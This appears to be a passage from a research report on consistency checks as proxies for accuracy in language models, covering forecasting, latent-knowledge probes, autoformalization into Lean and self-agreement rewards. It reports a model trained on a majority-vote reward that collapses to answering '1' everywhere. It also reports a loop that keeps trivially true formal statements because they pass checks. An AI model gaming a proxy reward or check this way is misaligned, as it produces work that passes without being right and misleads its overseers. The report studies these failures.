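| Expected evidence | F(A) = F(A given B) · F(B) + F(A given not B) · (1 − F(B)) | 0.20 | −0.11 | passes |

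Luck probably inflates the correlation of a check chosen as the best of ten after seeing the results. But the conditional check came first on the website questions and a close second on the news questions, so luck is unlikely to explain all of its success. The correlation for the negation check, probably the first check most people would think of, had the wrong sign on the news questions.

A more serious difficulty is that a more capable model may be both more consistent and more accurate, without either causing the other. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge this and, for comparison, correlated the forecasters' Brier scores with their error rates on MMLU, a general test of knowledge. The correlation was 0.55 on the website questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The conditional check correlated more strongly with Brier scores, so it may measure something about forecasting that a general test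 does not. But the evidence is thin because the study had few forecasters, and many of them were the same model with a different prompt.

These correlations also come from comparing different forecasters. The officer has one forecaster and wants to know which of its forecasts to trust. The correlations do not show that its consistent forecasts are more accurate than its inconsistent ones. Some metrics for factual summaries had the same weakness.

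### Making a forecaster more consistent

One way to separate consistency from general ability is to make a forecaster more consistent and see whether it also becomes more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster to test this. It takes a question, generates related questions, and asks an ordinary model for a forecast on each. It then calculates the consistent values the bettor would move those forecasts to, and returns the one for the original question. For the event with forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, it would return about 0.45.

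ArbitrageForecaster does not guarantee consistency, even on the check it uses. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 for a question, 0.6 for a paraphrase of it, and 0.7 for a paraphrase of the paraphrase. ArbitrageForecaster combines each forecast with the one for the next paraphrase and returns about 0.55 for the original question and 0.65 for the first paraphrase, which still disagree. The researchers therefore also applied it to its own output, up to four times.

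With GPT-4o-mini as the ordinary model, this improved consistency on the negation, paraphrase and expected evidence checks it used. It did not reliably improve consistency on other checks or the accuracy of the forecasts. Running it was expensive, so the researchers tried only a few combinations of checks, none of which included the conditional checks that had correlated best with accuracy. An earlier experiment by Fluri and colleagues had a similar result. They told GPT-4 to write down the opposite of each question and answer both together. The share of negation pairs whose probabilities added up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2 fell from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent, but large violations of the paraphrase check rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent.

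These results fit the causal variant of Goodhart's law. Consistency and accuracy may have been correlated because capable models have both, and adjusting the forecasts afterwards changes only their consistency.

A forecaster that always answers 50 per cent can pass most of the consistency checks without being accurate. Paleka and colleagues point out that it passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks, the same three they used in ArbitrageForecaster. By their formulas, it also passes four others. It fails the conditional check because 0.5 · 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. The three checks it fails had the highest correlations with accuracy on the news questions. One of them, the "but" check, had a correlation of only 0.20 on the website questions, so a check is not necessarily useful just because this forecaster fails it.

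Passing all ten checks would not guarantee accuracy either, because a forecaster passes them all if its probabilities come from a single coherent picture of the world, even a false one. The linearity test has the same limitation. Paleka and colleagues expect that it would be hard for a forecaster to satisfy many checks without a consistent model of the world. They suggest choosing the checks at random during training, or having an adversary look for ones the forecaster will fail.

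### Consistent answers that are wrong

Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, treat consistency as a necessary criterion for understanding. They ask a model a question, have it paraphrase or translate the question, and then ask the new version. Because the model rewords the question itself, this partly answers the objection that a paraphrase may have changed the meaning. A model can still be consistently wrong, as in their example of one that answers "Marrakesh" in English and "Marrakesch" in German when the right answer is Rabat. Questions with known answers make it possible to count how often this happens.

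Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2024), in *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?*, measured how common such errors are in 26 models, including GPT-3.5-turbo and several generations of Llama. They asked 3,000 questions about facts that the models had probably seen in training, and 3,000 about future events or invented people, which the models could not answer. They then put each answer into 20 multiple-choice versions of its question, alongside similar wrong answers and "unsure". The consistency score was the share of versions in which the model chose its original answer.

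Models tended to be more consistent when they were right, so repetition is some evidence that an answer is correct. But models that repeated their right answers more often also repeated their wrong ones more often. Across the 26 models, the correlation between these two rates was 0.81 when the prompt contained no examples and 0.78 when it contained four. It fell to 0.51 when the prompt also included two examples of being unsure. Larger models were more consistent even when they were wrong.

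Consistency may become less informative as models improve. Suppose a model repeats 90 per cent of its right answers and 45 per cent of its wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, a repeated answer has twice the original odds of being right. If a larger model repeats 95 per cent of its right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones, repetition multiplies the odds by only 1.19. The larger model may still be right more often, but the check is less useful for finding its mistakes.

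Some checks compare a model's answers with its own judgement of them. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of ChatGPT that answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. If a check only asks a model whether its own answer is correct, the model can pass by always saying yes. To prevent this, the researchers sometimes asked for a deliberately wrong answer, which a consistent model should then reject, or made the model choose between two options in random order. GPT-4 was consistent 75.8 per cent of the time.

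They also trained a smaller model, Alpaca-30B, on its own consistent responses. Its consistency rose from 60 to over 90 per cent, and its answers and judgements improved. ArbitrageForecaster had no such benefit, possibly because Alpaca's judgements helped to filter out bad answers, whereas ArbitrageForecaster only moved existing numbers closer together. Whether accuracy still improves when agreement itself becomes the reward is a separate question.

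Rates from different studies are hard to compare because researchers define consistency differently. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, found no agreed definition in work from 2019 to 2025. They also warn that asking the same question repeatedly at a high temperature can exaggerate inconsistency, because the model then produces words that it would normally rarely produce.

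### Contrast-consistent search

A model may give a false answer even though its internal state distinguishes true from false. It may, for example, have learned to imitate a common misconception. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to use consistency to find the truth inside the model instead of in its answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search, needs no labels. It works on *activations*, the numbers that a neural network computes as it processes a text:

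1. Turn each yes/no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run the model on both and record its activations.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. This largely removes the difference due to the last word.
4. Train a *probe*, a small program that turns a weighted sum of the activations into a number between 0 and 1. Its outputs for the two texts, p⁺ and p⁻, are meant to be the probabilities that "Yes" and "No" are the right answers.

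Training adjusts the probe to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all questions:

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is the confidence loss, which is zero when one of them is 0. Each term penalizes a trivial solution that the other allows. A probe that always outputs 0.5 has no consistency loss but a confidence loss of 0.25, while one that always outputs 0 has no confidence loss but a consistency loss of 1. The total is zero only if one output is 1 and the other is 0.

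The loss is the same, or nearly the same, if the probe swaps true and false for every statement. Burns and colleagues therefore reported the accuracy of whichever interpretation scored higher, though they also describe a way to choose between the two without labels, using statements joined with "and".

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probe was right 71.2 per cent of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted for any bias towards one option, were right 67.2 per cent of the time, and a probe trained with correct labels reached 83.7 per cent. Contrast-consistent search also seemed to resist misleading prompts. When the researchers began the prompt with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of the model UnifiedQA fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the probe's rose from 82.1 to 83.8. However, correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model, so the unfamiliar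 prompt may have caused the drop rather than the wrong answers.

A probe trained on one task often worked on others. For example, a probe trained on product reviews also worked on questions about a text. This makes it less likely that the probe had just learned a peculiarity of one dataset. Burns and colleagues explain their results by arguing that truth has a structure that few other features in a language model are likely to share.

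### Other features with the same structure

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that a probe can reach the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes/no property of the questions. Let h be 1 if a question has the property, such as an even number of letters, and 0 if it does not. Suppose a probe outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, regardless of whether the answers are true. Its consistency loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0, and its confidence loss is also 0 because either h or 1 − h is 0.

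A second theorem covers probes with outputs between 0 and 1. Wherever such a probe's answer differs from the chosen property, replacing p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ makes the answer match the property. Outputs of 0.8 and 0.3, for example, become 0.2 and 0.7, and the consistency loss stays at 0.01. The total loss also stays the same, provided that the confidence loss treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike. The original formula does not, so Farquhar and colleagues corrected it.

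The theorems do not show that training will find these probes. A weighted sum of activations can detect an even number of letters only if the model represents that property linearly. The feature a probe learns therefore depends partly on which features are prominent in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues tested this experimentally.

Researchers gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and trained probes to tell positive reviews from negative ones. When they randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, 50 per cent. Many of the probes instead identified the added word with 100 per cent accuracy. Whether a probe did so depended on its random starting values.

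Real data seldom contain such an obvious distraction, so another experiment used a person's opinion as the distraction. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews and said, at random, either that she thought the review was positive or that she thought it was negative. The probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's actual sentiment. With a model trained to follow instructions, the result was equally clear only when Alice repeated her view several times. The probes may only have detected whether the proposed answer matched the word "positive" or "negative" earlier in the prompt, without representing her opinion at all.

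In a subtler version, the prompt said that Alice always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism, but never gave her opinion on the text in question. Almost half the probes then gave wrong answers about companies but still did well on other topics. Probes trained with correct labels worked well in all these experiments, so the activations still contained information about the right answer.

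The experiments also cast doubt on how much the consistency loss contributes. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which a set of numbers varies most, and it does not use consistency. In the original study by Burns and colleagues, it reached 70.1 per cent accuracy when applied to the differences between the "Yes" and "No" activations, against 71.2 per cent for contrast-consistent search. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods agreed more often than their accuracies alone would predict. Most of the success of contrast-consistent search may therefore come from comparing pairs of texts that differ only in their answer.

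The proof shows that a feature can satisfy the two conditions without being the truth, although the truth must satisfy them. Additional conditions might still exclude enough of the other features. For instance, a probe that detects "Banana" would probably fail a check on statements joined with "and". Farquhar and colleagues accept that further conditions could exclude such trivial features, but they expect other people's beliefs to be harder to exclude. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet. If those beliefs are coherent, they satisfy the same logical conditions as the truth.

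Burns has argued that only a few features of this kind would exist, so researchers could list them and identify the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues think there would be many. Their experiments do not settle the question, because the researchers added the distractions themselves. The experiments do show that an evaluator cannot tell from a low loss which feature she has found.

### Later methods for eliciting knowledge without labels

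Newer methods use the pretrained model itself to judge whether a set of answers belongs together. The best results come from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, assigns a label such as "true" or "false" to each of many claims, and scores the whole set D of labelled claims by

U(D) = α · M(D) − I(D)

M(D) measures mutual predictability. It is the sum of the log probabilities that the model assigns to each label given all the others. I(D) counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to the same question that are both labelled true. The constant α sets the balance between the two. Giving every claim the same label is a trivial solution for mutual predictability alone, and the count of contradictions helps to exclude it.

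Trying every possible set of labels is impractical, so the method starts with about eight random labels, then repeatedly adds or revises one and repairs any contradictions this causes. It keeps a change that raises the score. Early in the search, it also sometimes keeps one that lowers the score, which helps it escape a poor start.

The researchers found that, with Llama 3 models, these labels worked as well as correct ones on TruthfulQA and on a test of whether solutions to school mathematics problems were right. The method did better than labels from crowd workers on judgements of which reply was more helpful and harmless. It also identified which of two blog posts a man had written with 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 60 per cent for people. The blog result is the closest to the intended use, because the model could do something that its human judges could not.

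Wen and colleagues then used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it scored as well as a version trained with Anthropic's human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and programming. But the scores came from another reward model, so the comparison also relies on a proxy.

The method failed on a task that the researchers designed to make it fail. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. The method's labels were no more accurate than guesses. A method that looks for a coherent concept will find one that is already natural to the model, and the researchers' undisclosed preference for the sun was not such a concept.

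A method can fail because the intended concept is obscure or because another concept is more prominent. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tests several methods on political statements labeled for both factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked for political leaning, all the methods followed it. When the prompt asked for factual correctness, the labels from every method still matched political leaning better, except those from an ensemble of probes based on principal component analysis. On a set of online comments, most methods followed toxicity about as closely as sexual explicitness, or more closely, even when the prompt asked about explicitness. These competing concepts were already in the data, which partly answers the objection that Banana and Alice were artificial.

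*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods can work. It counts a set of labels as simple if a pretrained model finds it probable. Choosing the most coherent rule that fits a few known labels then means choosing the simplest, which is a standard way to avoid overfitting. The paper argues that pretrained models give the best guarantee of any available measure of simplicity, because they have learned from the largest sample of data. This is a reason to expect coherence to help on average, but it is a weaker reason where the training data make a common misconception more probable than the truth.

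The theory also assumes that some correct labels exist, and even a few can be valuable. Suppose a search produces two coherent sets of labels for political statements, one based on truth and the other on political leaning, and the sets agree on 70 per cent of statements. If people check 20 random statements, the probability that the sets agree on all of them is 0.7²⁰, or less than one in a thousand. But this only works if the sets differ on statements that people can check. What is true and what a well-informed person would believe may agree on all of those statements, and differ only where the model has information that its evaluators lack.

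## A controlled study of a full battery: translating mathematics into formal language

*Autoformalization* is the automatic translation of ordinary mathematical text into a formal language, such as Lean or Isabelle, in which a computer can check proofs. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof, and its acceptance leaves hardly any doubt that the proof establishes the formal theorem. But the kernel checks only the formal text, so it cannot test whether the theorem means the same as the sentence it came from. This property, called faithfulness, is the target property in autoformalization.

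*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates the problem with the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set, such as the interval from 0 to 1, attains its maximum. For a non-empty compact set K and a continuous function f, a faithful translation is

∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f(y) ≤ f(x)

which means that some point x is at least as high as every other. Now swap the two quantifiers:

∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f(y) ≤ f(x)

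This means only that for every point y there is a point where the function is at least as high. That is true of any function, because y itself is such a point. Lean would accept a one-line proof, and anyone who later relied on the theorem's name would think the real theorem had been proved. In a pilot study for the paper, 19 per cent of a leading model's translations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning in some way.

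A translation must compile in Lean to be correct, but compiling is only a necessary condition. *MathAtlas* (2026), a benchmark of graduate-level mathematics, therefore counts a translation as correct only if it compiles and is faithful. *FaithformBench* (2026) adds that a true statement must not become false, nor a false statement true. A translator that turns "every prime is odd" into "every prime greater than 2 is odd" fails the second condition because it has corrected its source. *FaithformBench* points out that meeting these conditions is still not sufficient. The maximum theorem with its quantifiers swapped meets both, since the original and the translation are both true.

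As with summaries, there are many correct versions, so comparing the translation with an expert's does not settle the matter.

### Eight checks and a loop

In *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026) built a battery of eight tests for faithfulness, then removed individual tests to see what each contributed. They divided correctness of translation into four criteria (grounding, statement, coverage and inference) and assigned one test to each. The other four test whether the text is well formed.

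| Check | Condition | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | The text parses | Prover |
| Types | Every expression is of the right kind for its place | Prover |
| Document structure | The file has a valid layout | Prover |
| Other errors | The prover reports nothing else | Prover |
| Grounding | Every symbol stands for something in the source or the standard library | LLM judge |
| Statement | Every formal statement means what its source sentence means | LLM judge |
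| Coverage | Every claim in the source has a formal counterpart | LLM judge |
| Reasoning chain (inference) | The premises and steps connect to the conclusion | LLM judge, plus some prover errors |

The prover is Lean or Isabelle, and the judge inside the battery is GPT-5.4-mini, which votes three times on each question. The translating model leaves every proof blank, which both languages allow, so in this study "accepted by the prover" means that a statement is well formed, not that anyone has proved it.

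Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, writes a first draft. If the draft fails a check, the model receives a list of the failing parts and revises it, up to five times. Once a version passes all eight checks, the loop keeps it and stops. Until then, the loop keeps any revision that improves the prover's result, even if the judges find new faults in it. If the prover's result stays the same, the loop keeps the revision only if it removes at least one fault the judges found and adds none.

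Xu and colleagues ran this on four datasets. ProofNet has 182 undergraduate problems and miniF2F has 244 competition problems, both for translation into Lean. ProntoQA has 200 artificial logic puzzles and e-SNLI has 100 everyday inferences, each with a short explanation. These two are for translation into Isabelle.

One ProofNet problem shows the kind of error the checks have to catch. It asks for a proof that, for a prime p of the form 4t + 1, a is a primitive root modulo p exactly when −a is. (The powers of a primitive root give every remainder except 0 on division by p.) The model wrote a statement about natural numbers, with p − a in place of −a, and Lean accepted it. But in Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, and p − a cannot replace −a when a is larger than p.

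A worse fault is that the model's statement is trivially true, because both sides of the equivalence are false for every a. The library term it uses requires that the p-th power of a number be exactly 1 and that no smaller positive power be 1. No natural number satisfies this, since only 1 has a positive power equal to 1, and its first power is already 1.

The coverage check passed this translation because every claim had a counterpart. The statement check rejected it, mainly because of the subtraction. The model's next two revisions correctly used arithmetic modulo p, but Lean rejected one for a type error and the other for a name that does not exist. The loop went back to the trivial version, which compiled.

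### When an extra check does harm

Xu and colleagues count a rejection as a positive result, so their "false positive" is what this report calls a false rejection, and their "false negative" is what it calls a false pass.

Their main theorem on filtering concerns a loop that returns the first draft to pass its checks. Let w be its pass-but-wrong rate and c the share of all problems for which it returns a right answer that passes. Now add a check that rejects a share f of those right answers and passes a share m of the wrong ones. The new pass-but-wrong rate w′ satisfies

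m · w ≤ w′ ≤ w + c · f

Suppose the original loop returns a right answer to 70 of 100 problems, a wrong answer to 10, and no passing answer to 20. The extra check rejects 10 per cent of the right answers and passes 50 per cent of the wrong ones. Five wrong answers still pass, so the new rate of wrong answers is at least 5 per cent. The check rejects the other 5 wrong answers and 7 right ones, so the loop continues on those 12 problems. In the worst case, it returns a wrong answer to all 12, and the rate is 17 per cent. The 20 unanswered problems stay unanswered, because an extra check cannot make a failing draft pass.

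So the new rate lies between 5 and 17 per cent, a range that includes the original 10 per cent. If a share h of the 12 reopened problems end with a wrong answer that passes, the new rate is 5 + 12h per cent. The check raises the rate if h is above 5/12, or about 42 per cent. Without retries the rate could not rise, because all 12 problems would go unanswered.

A strictly necessary test is useful in practice because it never rejects a right answer, so under this theorem it cannot raise the pass-but-wrong rate, however many wrong answers it misses. Unlike the judges' checks, the prover's checks have this property by definition in the study, because Xu and colleagues count a translation as right only if the prover accepts it.

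The proof assumes that both loops go through the same drafts in the same order and get the same verdicts. In a real loop, an extra check also changes the feedback to the model, and therefore the later drafts. Xu and colleagues leave that case open. Their removal experiments also change the feedback, so they test the theory under conditions the proof doesn't cover.

### How a right draft gets damaged

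A false rejection also sends a correct draft back for revision. The loop returns a first draft unchanged if it passes every check, so a correct first draft can become wrong only if a check rejects it. The share of problems where a correct first draft becomes wrong is therefore at most the share where a correct first draft fails a check.

The damage occurs only if the loop also keeps a bad revision. This may happen because no check covers that kind of change, the relevant checks miss it, or the revision improves the prover's result enough to outweigh the judges' objections.

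The reasoning-chain check creates this risk on e-SNLI. One item describes two wet women holding hands with "a long building and buses in the background", and concludes that women are in the city. Its explanation is only that there are women because there are two women. A faithful translation has to preserve this gap, and the study's human annotators passed translations that did. The check, however, requires a statement that connects the women to a city. The model planned to add a rule that a long building and buses in the background mean a city, which the source does not state, but its revision failed on a syntax error. So a connected argument, though desirable, is not a necessary condition for a faithful translation when the source argument has a gap.

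On another e-SNLI item, a revision aimed at the reasoning chain did pass the statement check, even though it added the premise that someone was human, which is plausible but not in the source.

Annotators compared the first draft with the final output for 25 problems in each dataset. On e-SNLI, revision fixed 4 translations and broke 2, which raised the number of right translations from 11 to 13. In both broken cases, a revision had added content to the premises that the statement check did not flag. Six right first drafts had failed a check and been sent for revision, so revision broke a third of them. Revision fixed 2 ProofNet and 4 miniF2F translations and broke none in either dataset. On ProntoQA, all 25 first drafts were right, and the 6 that failed a check were still right after revision.

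The sample deliberately contains many problems on which two judges disagreed, so these percentages do not describe the full datasets. For those, Xu and colleagues used an LLM judge, and estimated that revision fixed 9.7 per cent of all e-SNLI problems and broke 3.7 per cent. In 32.3 per cent, a first draft that the judge rated correct failed a check. False rejections are common, but most do not leave the final translation wrong.

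The rule that puts the prover first also causes damage. When Xu and colleagues looked for losses of meaning on the Lean datasets, this time ignoring whether the prover accepted the text, they could trace five to a particular revision. The loop had kept three of these revisions because they improved the prover's result, two of them despite new objections from the judges. Across all four datasets, every newly failing statement in a kept revision came from an attempt to fix types, the reasoning chain or syntax. A rule that also gave weight to the judges' objections would prevent some of this damage, though it would probably keep more drafts that do not compile.

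### Removing one check at a time

The removal experiments used ProofNet and e-SNLI. The table gives percentages of all problems, averaged over three runs. An output passes if it satisfies all the checks that remain.

| Check removed | ProofNet: passes | ProofNet: passes but wrong | e-SNLI: passes | e-SNLI: passes but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0 | 9.0 | 50.3 | 10.7 |
| Statement | 88.1 | 15.2 | 84.7 | 28.0 |
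| Coverage | 81.9 | 9.7 | 56.0 | 11.0 |
| Grounding | 81.1 | 8.6 | 50.7 | 11.0 |
| Reasoning chain | 88.8 | 30.4 | 64.3 | 13.0 |
| Syntax | 83.7 | 15.0 | 52.0 | 15.3 |
| Types | 87.4 | 28.4 | 50.3 | 10.3 |

Of the three checks that only compare the output with its source, the statement check matters most. Without it, the pass-but-wrong rate rises from 9.0 to 15.2 per cent on ProofNet and from 10.7 to 28.0 per cent on e-SNLI. The check also removes right answers from the passing set, far more of them on e-SNLI than on ProofNet. Subtracting the wrong answers from the passing ones shows that, without the check, the share of problems with a right answer that passes rises from 72.0 to 72.9 per cent on ProofNet and from 39.6 to 56.7 per cent on e-SNLI. On e-SNLI, the check therefore removes about one right answer from the passing set for every wrong one.

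The statement check hardly changes the overall quality of the translations. Among all outputs, including those that fail a check, 75.6 per cent are faithful with the statement check and 73.6 per cent without it on ProofNet. On e-SNLI, the figures are 63.3 and 62.0 per cent. Neither difference is statistically significant. The statement check is useful for deciding which translations to trust, but there is little evidence that its feedback helps the model write better ones.

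Most of the improvement in translation probably comes from the prover. Reflexion, an earlier method that feeds back only the prover's errors and the model's reflections on them, produced 72.0 per cent faithful translations on ProofNet. The full loop scored 3.6 points higher, partly because it included hints about library names, which Reflexion lacked.

Removing the types check appears to have a huge effect on ProofNet, mostly because it lets through malformed text that anyone could detect by running Lean. Without the check, 87.4 per cent of outputs pass the remaining seven checks, but only 66.3 per cent would pass all eight. The loop stops at drafts with type errors, which count as wrong because Lean rejects them, and these drafts account for most of the rise to 28.4 per cent.

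The same applies to the reasoning-chain check on ProofNet. Of the failures resolved by revisions that were kept, 95 per cent were prover errors, such as names that do not exist. On e-SNLI, every failure of this check came from the LLM judge. Removing the check there raised the share of right answers that pass from 39.6 to 51.3 per cent, and raised the pass-but-wrong rate by only 2.3 points. An evaluator might well keep this check for mathematics and drop it for everyday inferences.

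Before the runs, Xu and colleagues recorded predictions for 36 of 40 outcomes. Twenty-five were in the predicted direction, 13 of them significantly, and none went significantly the other way. This is moderate support for the theory. Many of the predictions were only that a rate would not fall or would stay the same, and removing the reasoning-chain check had the largest effect but was not covered by a prediction.

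### Which results depend on people and which on a model

The human-labelled sample is small. Annotators judged 25 problems per dataset before and after revision, and labelled a separate 25 first drafts per dataset, part by part. All the error rates for individual judges come from these 100 drafts, of which 34 were wrong.

By this measure, the statement check missed 73.3 per cent of errors on ProofNet and 9.8 per cent on miniF2F. The ProofNet figure depends heavily on a correction for how the sample was drawn, without which the check missed about 6 of 13 faulty drafts, or 46 per cent. The miniF2F figure comes from only 6 faulty drafts. The check is probably much weaker on undergraduate mathematics than on competition problems, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

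The coverage check missed 92 per cent of the unfaithful outputs that the statement check had missed, largely because its instructions require the judge to count a claim as covered even if the formal version gets it wrong. The two checks therefore do not reliably catch each other's misses, unlike the linearity and neighbour tests for remainders. On e-SNLI, the coverage check also rejected 47.5 per cent of the drafts that annotators considered complete.

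The pass-but-wrong rates in the removal experiments depend mostly on an LLM judge outside the loop, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is also the model that writes the translations. Human labels replace its verdict only on the few outputs that annotators read. Xu and colleagues chose it because the loop revises its outputs to satisfy GPT-5.4-mini, so scoring by GPT-5.4-mini would have favoured the loop. But on ProofNet the outside judge missed 72.1 per cent of wrong translations and rejected 2.9 per cent of right ones. If those error rates held for outputs that pass the battery, a measured pass-but-wrong rate of 9.0 per cent would correspond to a true rate of about 27 per cent. This estimate is based on only 13 wrong drafts and could be far off, but 9.0 per cent is very likely too low.

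Comparing two runs scored by the same judge is more reliable than trusting either run's rate alone, but it can still mislead. Neither run counts errors that both judges miss, so if there are many of these, the experiment overstates the proportion of errors that the statement check removes. The results on prover acceptance don't have this weakness, because the prover, not a judge, determines them.

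Better judges will require better test data. *MathAtlas* includes 200 graduate-level translations that all compile, each labelled for whether it matches its source. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, object that a single verdict on a whole statement does not show which expressions correspond. Their benchmark has 460 items and 4,982 links between phrases in the source and the formal text, each with its own label. In the primitive-root problem, such links would draw attention to the library term that made the statement trivial, as well as to the subtraction.

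### Proofs of the wrong statement

A mismatch is especially misleading once someone has proved the formal statement, because the proof is beyond dispute. Several cases from 2025 and 2026 show how mismatches arise.

Developers measured automatic provers on some formal statements that were too easy. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) reports at least three olympiad problems in miniF2F whose formal version was strictly weaker than the original or did not match it. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found problems whose formal statement included the solution when the original text did not, so a prover only has to confirm an answer that a contestant would have to find.

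In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved a Lean version of problem 124 from a website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions. In a forum thread about the result, Nguyễn's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), Kevin Buzzard wrote that the first step was for someone who knew the problem to confirm that the formal statement was correct. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, replied that the proof was correct for a question Erdős had asked in two 1997 collections. But the original 1996 paper contained a harder version, and the proof appeared to establish nothing about it. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao's explanation that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of a known result.

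The Lean statement matched the text on the website, so a perfect statement check would have passed it. The text itself may not have matched what Erdős had in mind, though Bloom called this speculation. Checking that a translation is faithful to its source does not detect errors in the source.

Two versions of a problem can also differ in strength without either being a mistake. Erdős conjectured that, among n points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly 1 apart is at most n raised to the power 1 + C/log log n, for some constant C. A page on Reservoir, the package index for Lean, describes a formal disproof of exactly this statement. According to the page, the result is weaker than the version on a Lean benchmark, which requires an exponent that exceeds 1 by a fixed amount. Because C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, point sets can exceed Erdős's limit without meeting that requirement,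 so the disproof does not solve the benchmark problem.

Such differences can change the count of solved problems considerably. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom examined the results of an AI agent that Tsoukalas and colleagues had run on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. The agent resolved nine statements, which came from seven problems, but only four of the seven were unambiguously solved. The outcome of the fifth depended on the meaning of "density". The agent disproved the statement under one reading and proved it under another, and a third reading remains open. It settled two of the three parts of the sixth problem and only a variant of the seventh.

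Adamczewski and Bloom designed their own benchmark of open Erdős problems to prevent this. Bloom reviewed each of the 18 conjectures that a model had translated, and chose the most representative version where an existing library offered several. A checking program then accepts a proof only if its statement, and every definition the statement depends on, is identical to the approved copy. It also rejects extra assumptions and runs the whole proof through the kernel again. Once a person has reviewed a statement, the program can check any number of attempted proofs of it. An autoformalization loop cannot work this way, because each output is a new statement that needs its own review.

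## Training experiments that reward agreement among a model's own answers

Xu and colleagues used their eight checks to revise translations and decide which to keep, without changing the model that wrote them. A developer can also train the model by using a test result as the reward in reinforcement learning. Agreement is an attractive reward because developers can measure it without an answer key or a judge. The model answers the same question many times, and a program counts how often the answers match.

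Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained models on mathematics problems with this *majority-vote reward*. Each training step works as follows:

1. The model writes 32 solutions to each of 16 problems.
2. For each problem, a program takes the most common final answer as the label.
3. A solution gets a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the label and 0 if it does not.
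4. Training makes solutions with an above-average reward for their problem more probable, and the others less probable.

The next step uses new problems and takes its votes from the changed model.

Suppose that 20 of the 32 solutions to a problem end in 18, 8 end in 24, and 4 end in other numbers. The solutions ending in 18 get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. The average reward is 0.625, so each solution ending in 18 is 0.375 above average and each of the others is 0.625 below it. If the right answer is 24, training on this problem makes the model more likely to give the wrong answer. If all 32 solutions agree, every reward equals the average and the problem has no effect.

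Agreement is a sign of correctness when right solutions reach the same answer and mistakes lead to many different ones. If a model solves a problem 40 per cent of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over six wrong answers, its majority vote will nearly always be right. If half its solutions contain the same mistake, the vote will usually be wrong, and taking more samples makes a wrong result more likely. Zheng and colleagues found that models which often repeat their right answers also tend to repeat their wrong ones.

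A model can increase its agreement in two ways that have very different effects on accuracy. For example, its most common answer might be right on 60 of 100 problems, where it comes up 70 per cent of the time. On the other 40, the most common answer is wrong and the right one comes up 20 per cent of the time. The model is then right 50 per cent of the time on average. If it learns to always give its most common answer to each problem, accuracy rises to 60 per cent and the reward reaches its maximum. It would also get the maximum reward by giving the same number as its answer to all 100 problems, regardless of how many it got right.

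### Accuracy that rises and then collapses

Shafayat and colleagues' main experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model. They trained it separately on three collections of competition problems: 12,000 from MATH, 919 from AIME (an American school contest), and 17,398 from DAPO, a harder collection. They then tested it on other contest problems. With each collection, the model's accuracy peaked at about twice its level before training. With MATH and AIME, it matched the best result of a model trained on the right answers, but with DAPO it reached only about three quarters of that model's final accuracy.

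On DAPO, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while accuracy kept improving slowly when the model was trained on the correct answers. As accuracy fell, the majority-vote reward and the *KL divergence* from the original model both rose suddenly. KL divergence measures how far the probabilities of the model's outputs have moved. The reward included a small penalty for this movement, but the penalty did not prevent the collapse.

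After 1,200 steps, the model answered 1 to every problem and surrounded the answer with random words. One problem, whose correct answer is eight, asks how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5. The model began a sensible solution before training, but afterwards it wrote "espionage—" and the answer 1. Accuracy also collapsed on MATH when training continued beyond two passes through the problems. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, collapsed on DAPO but remained stable on MATH.

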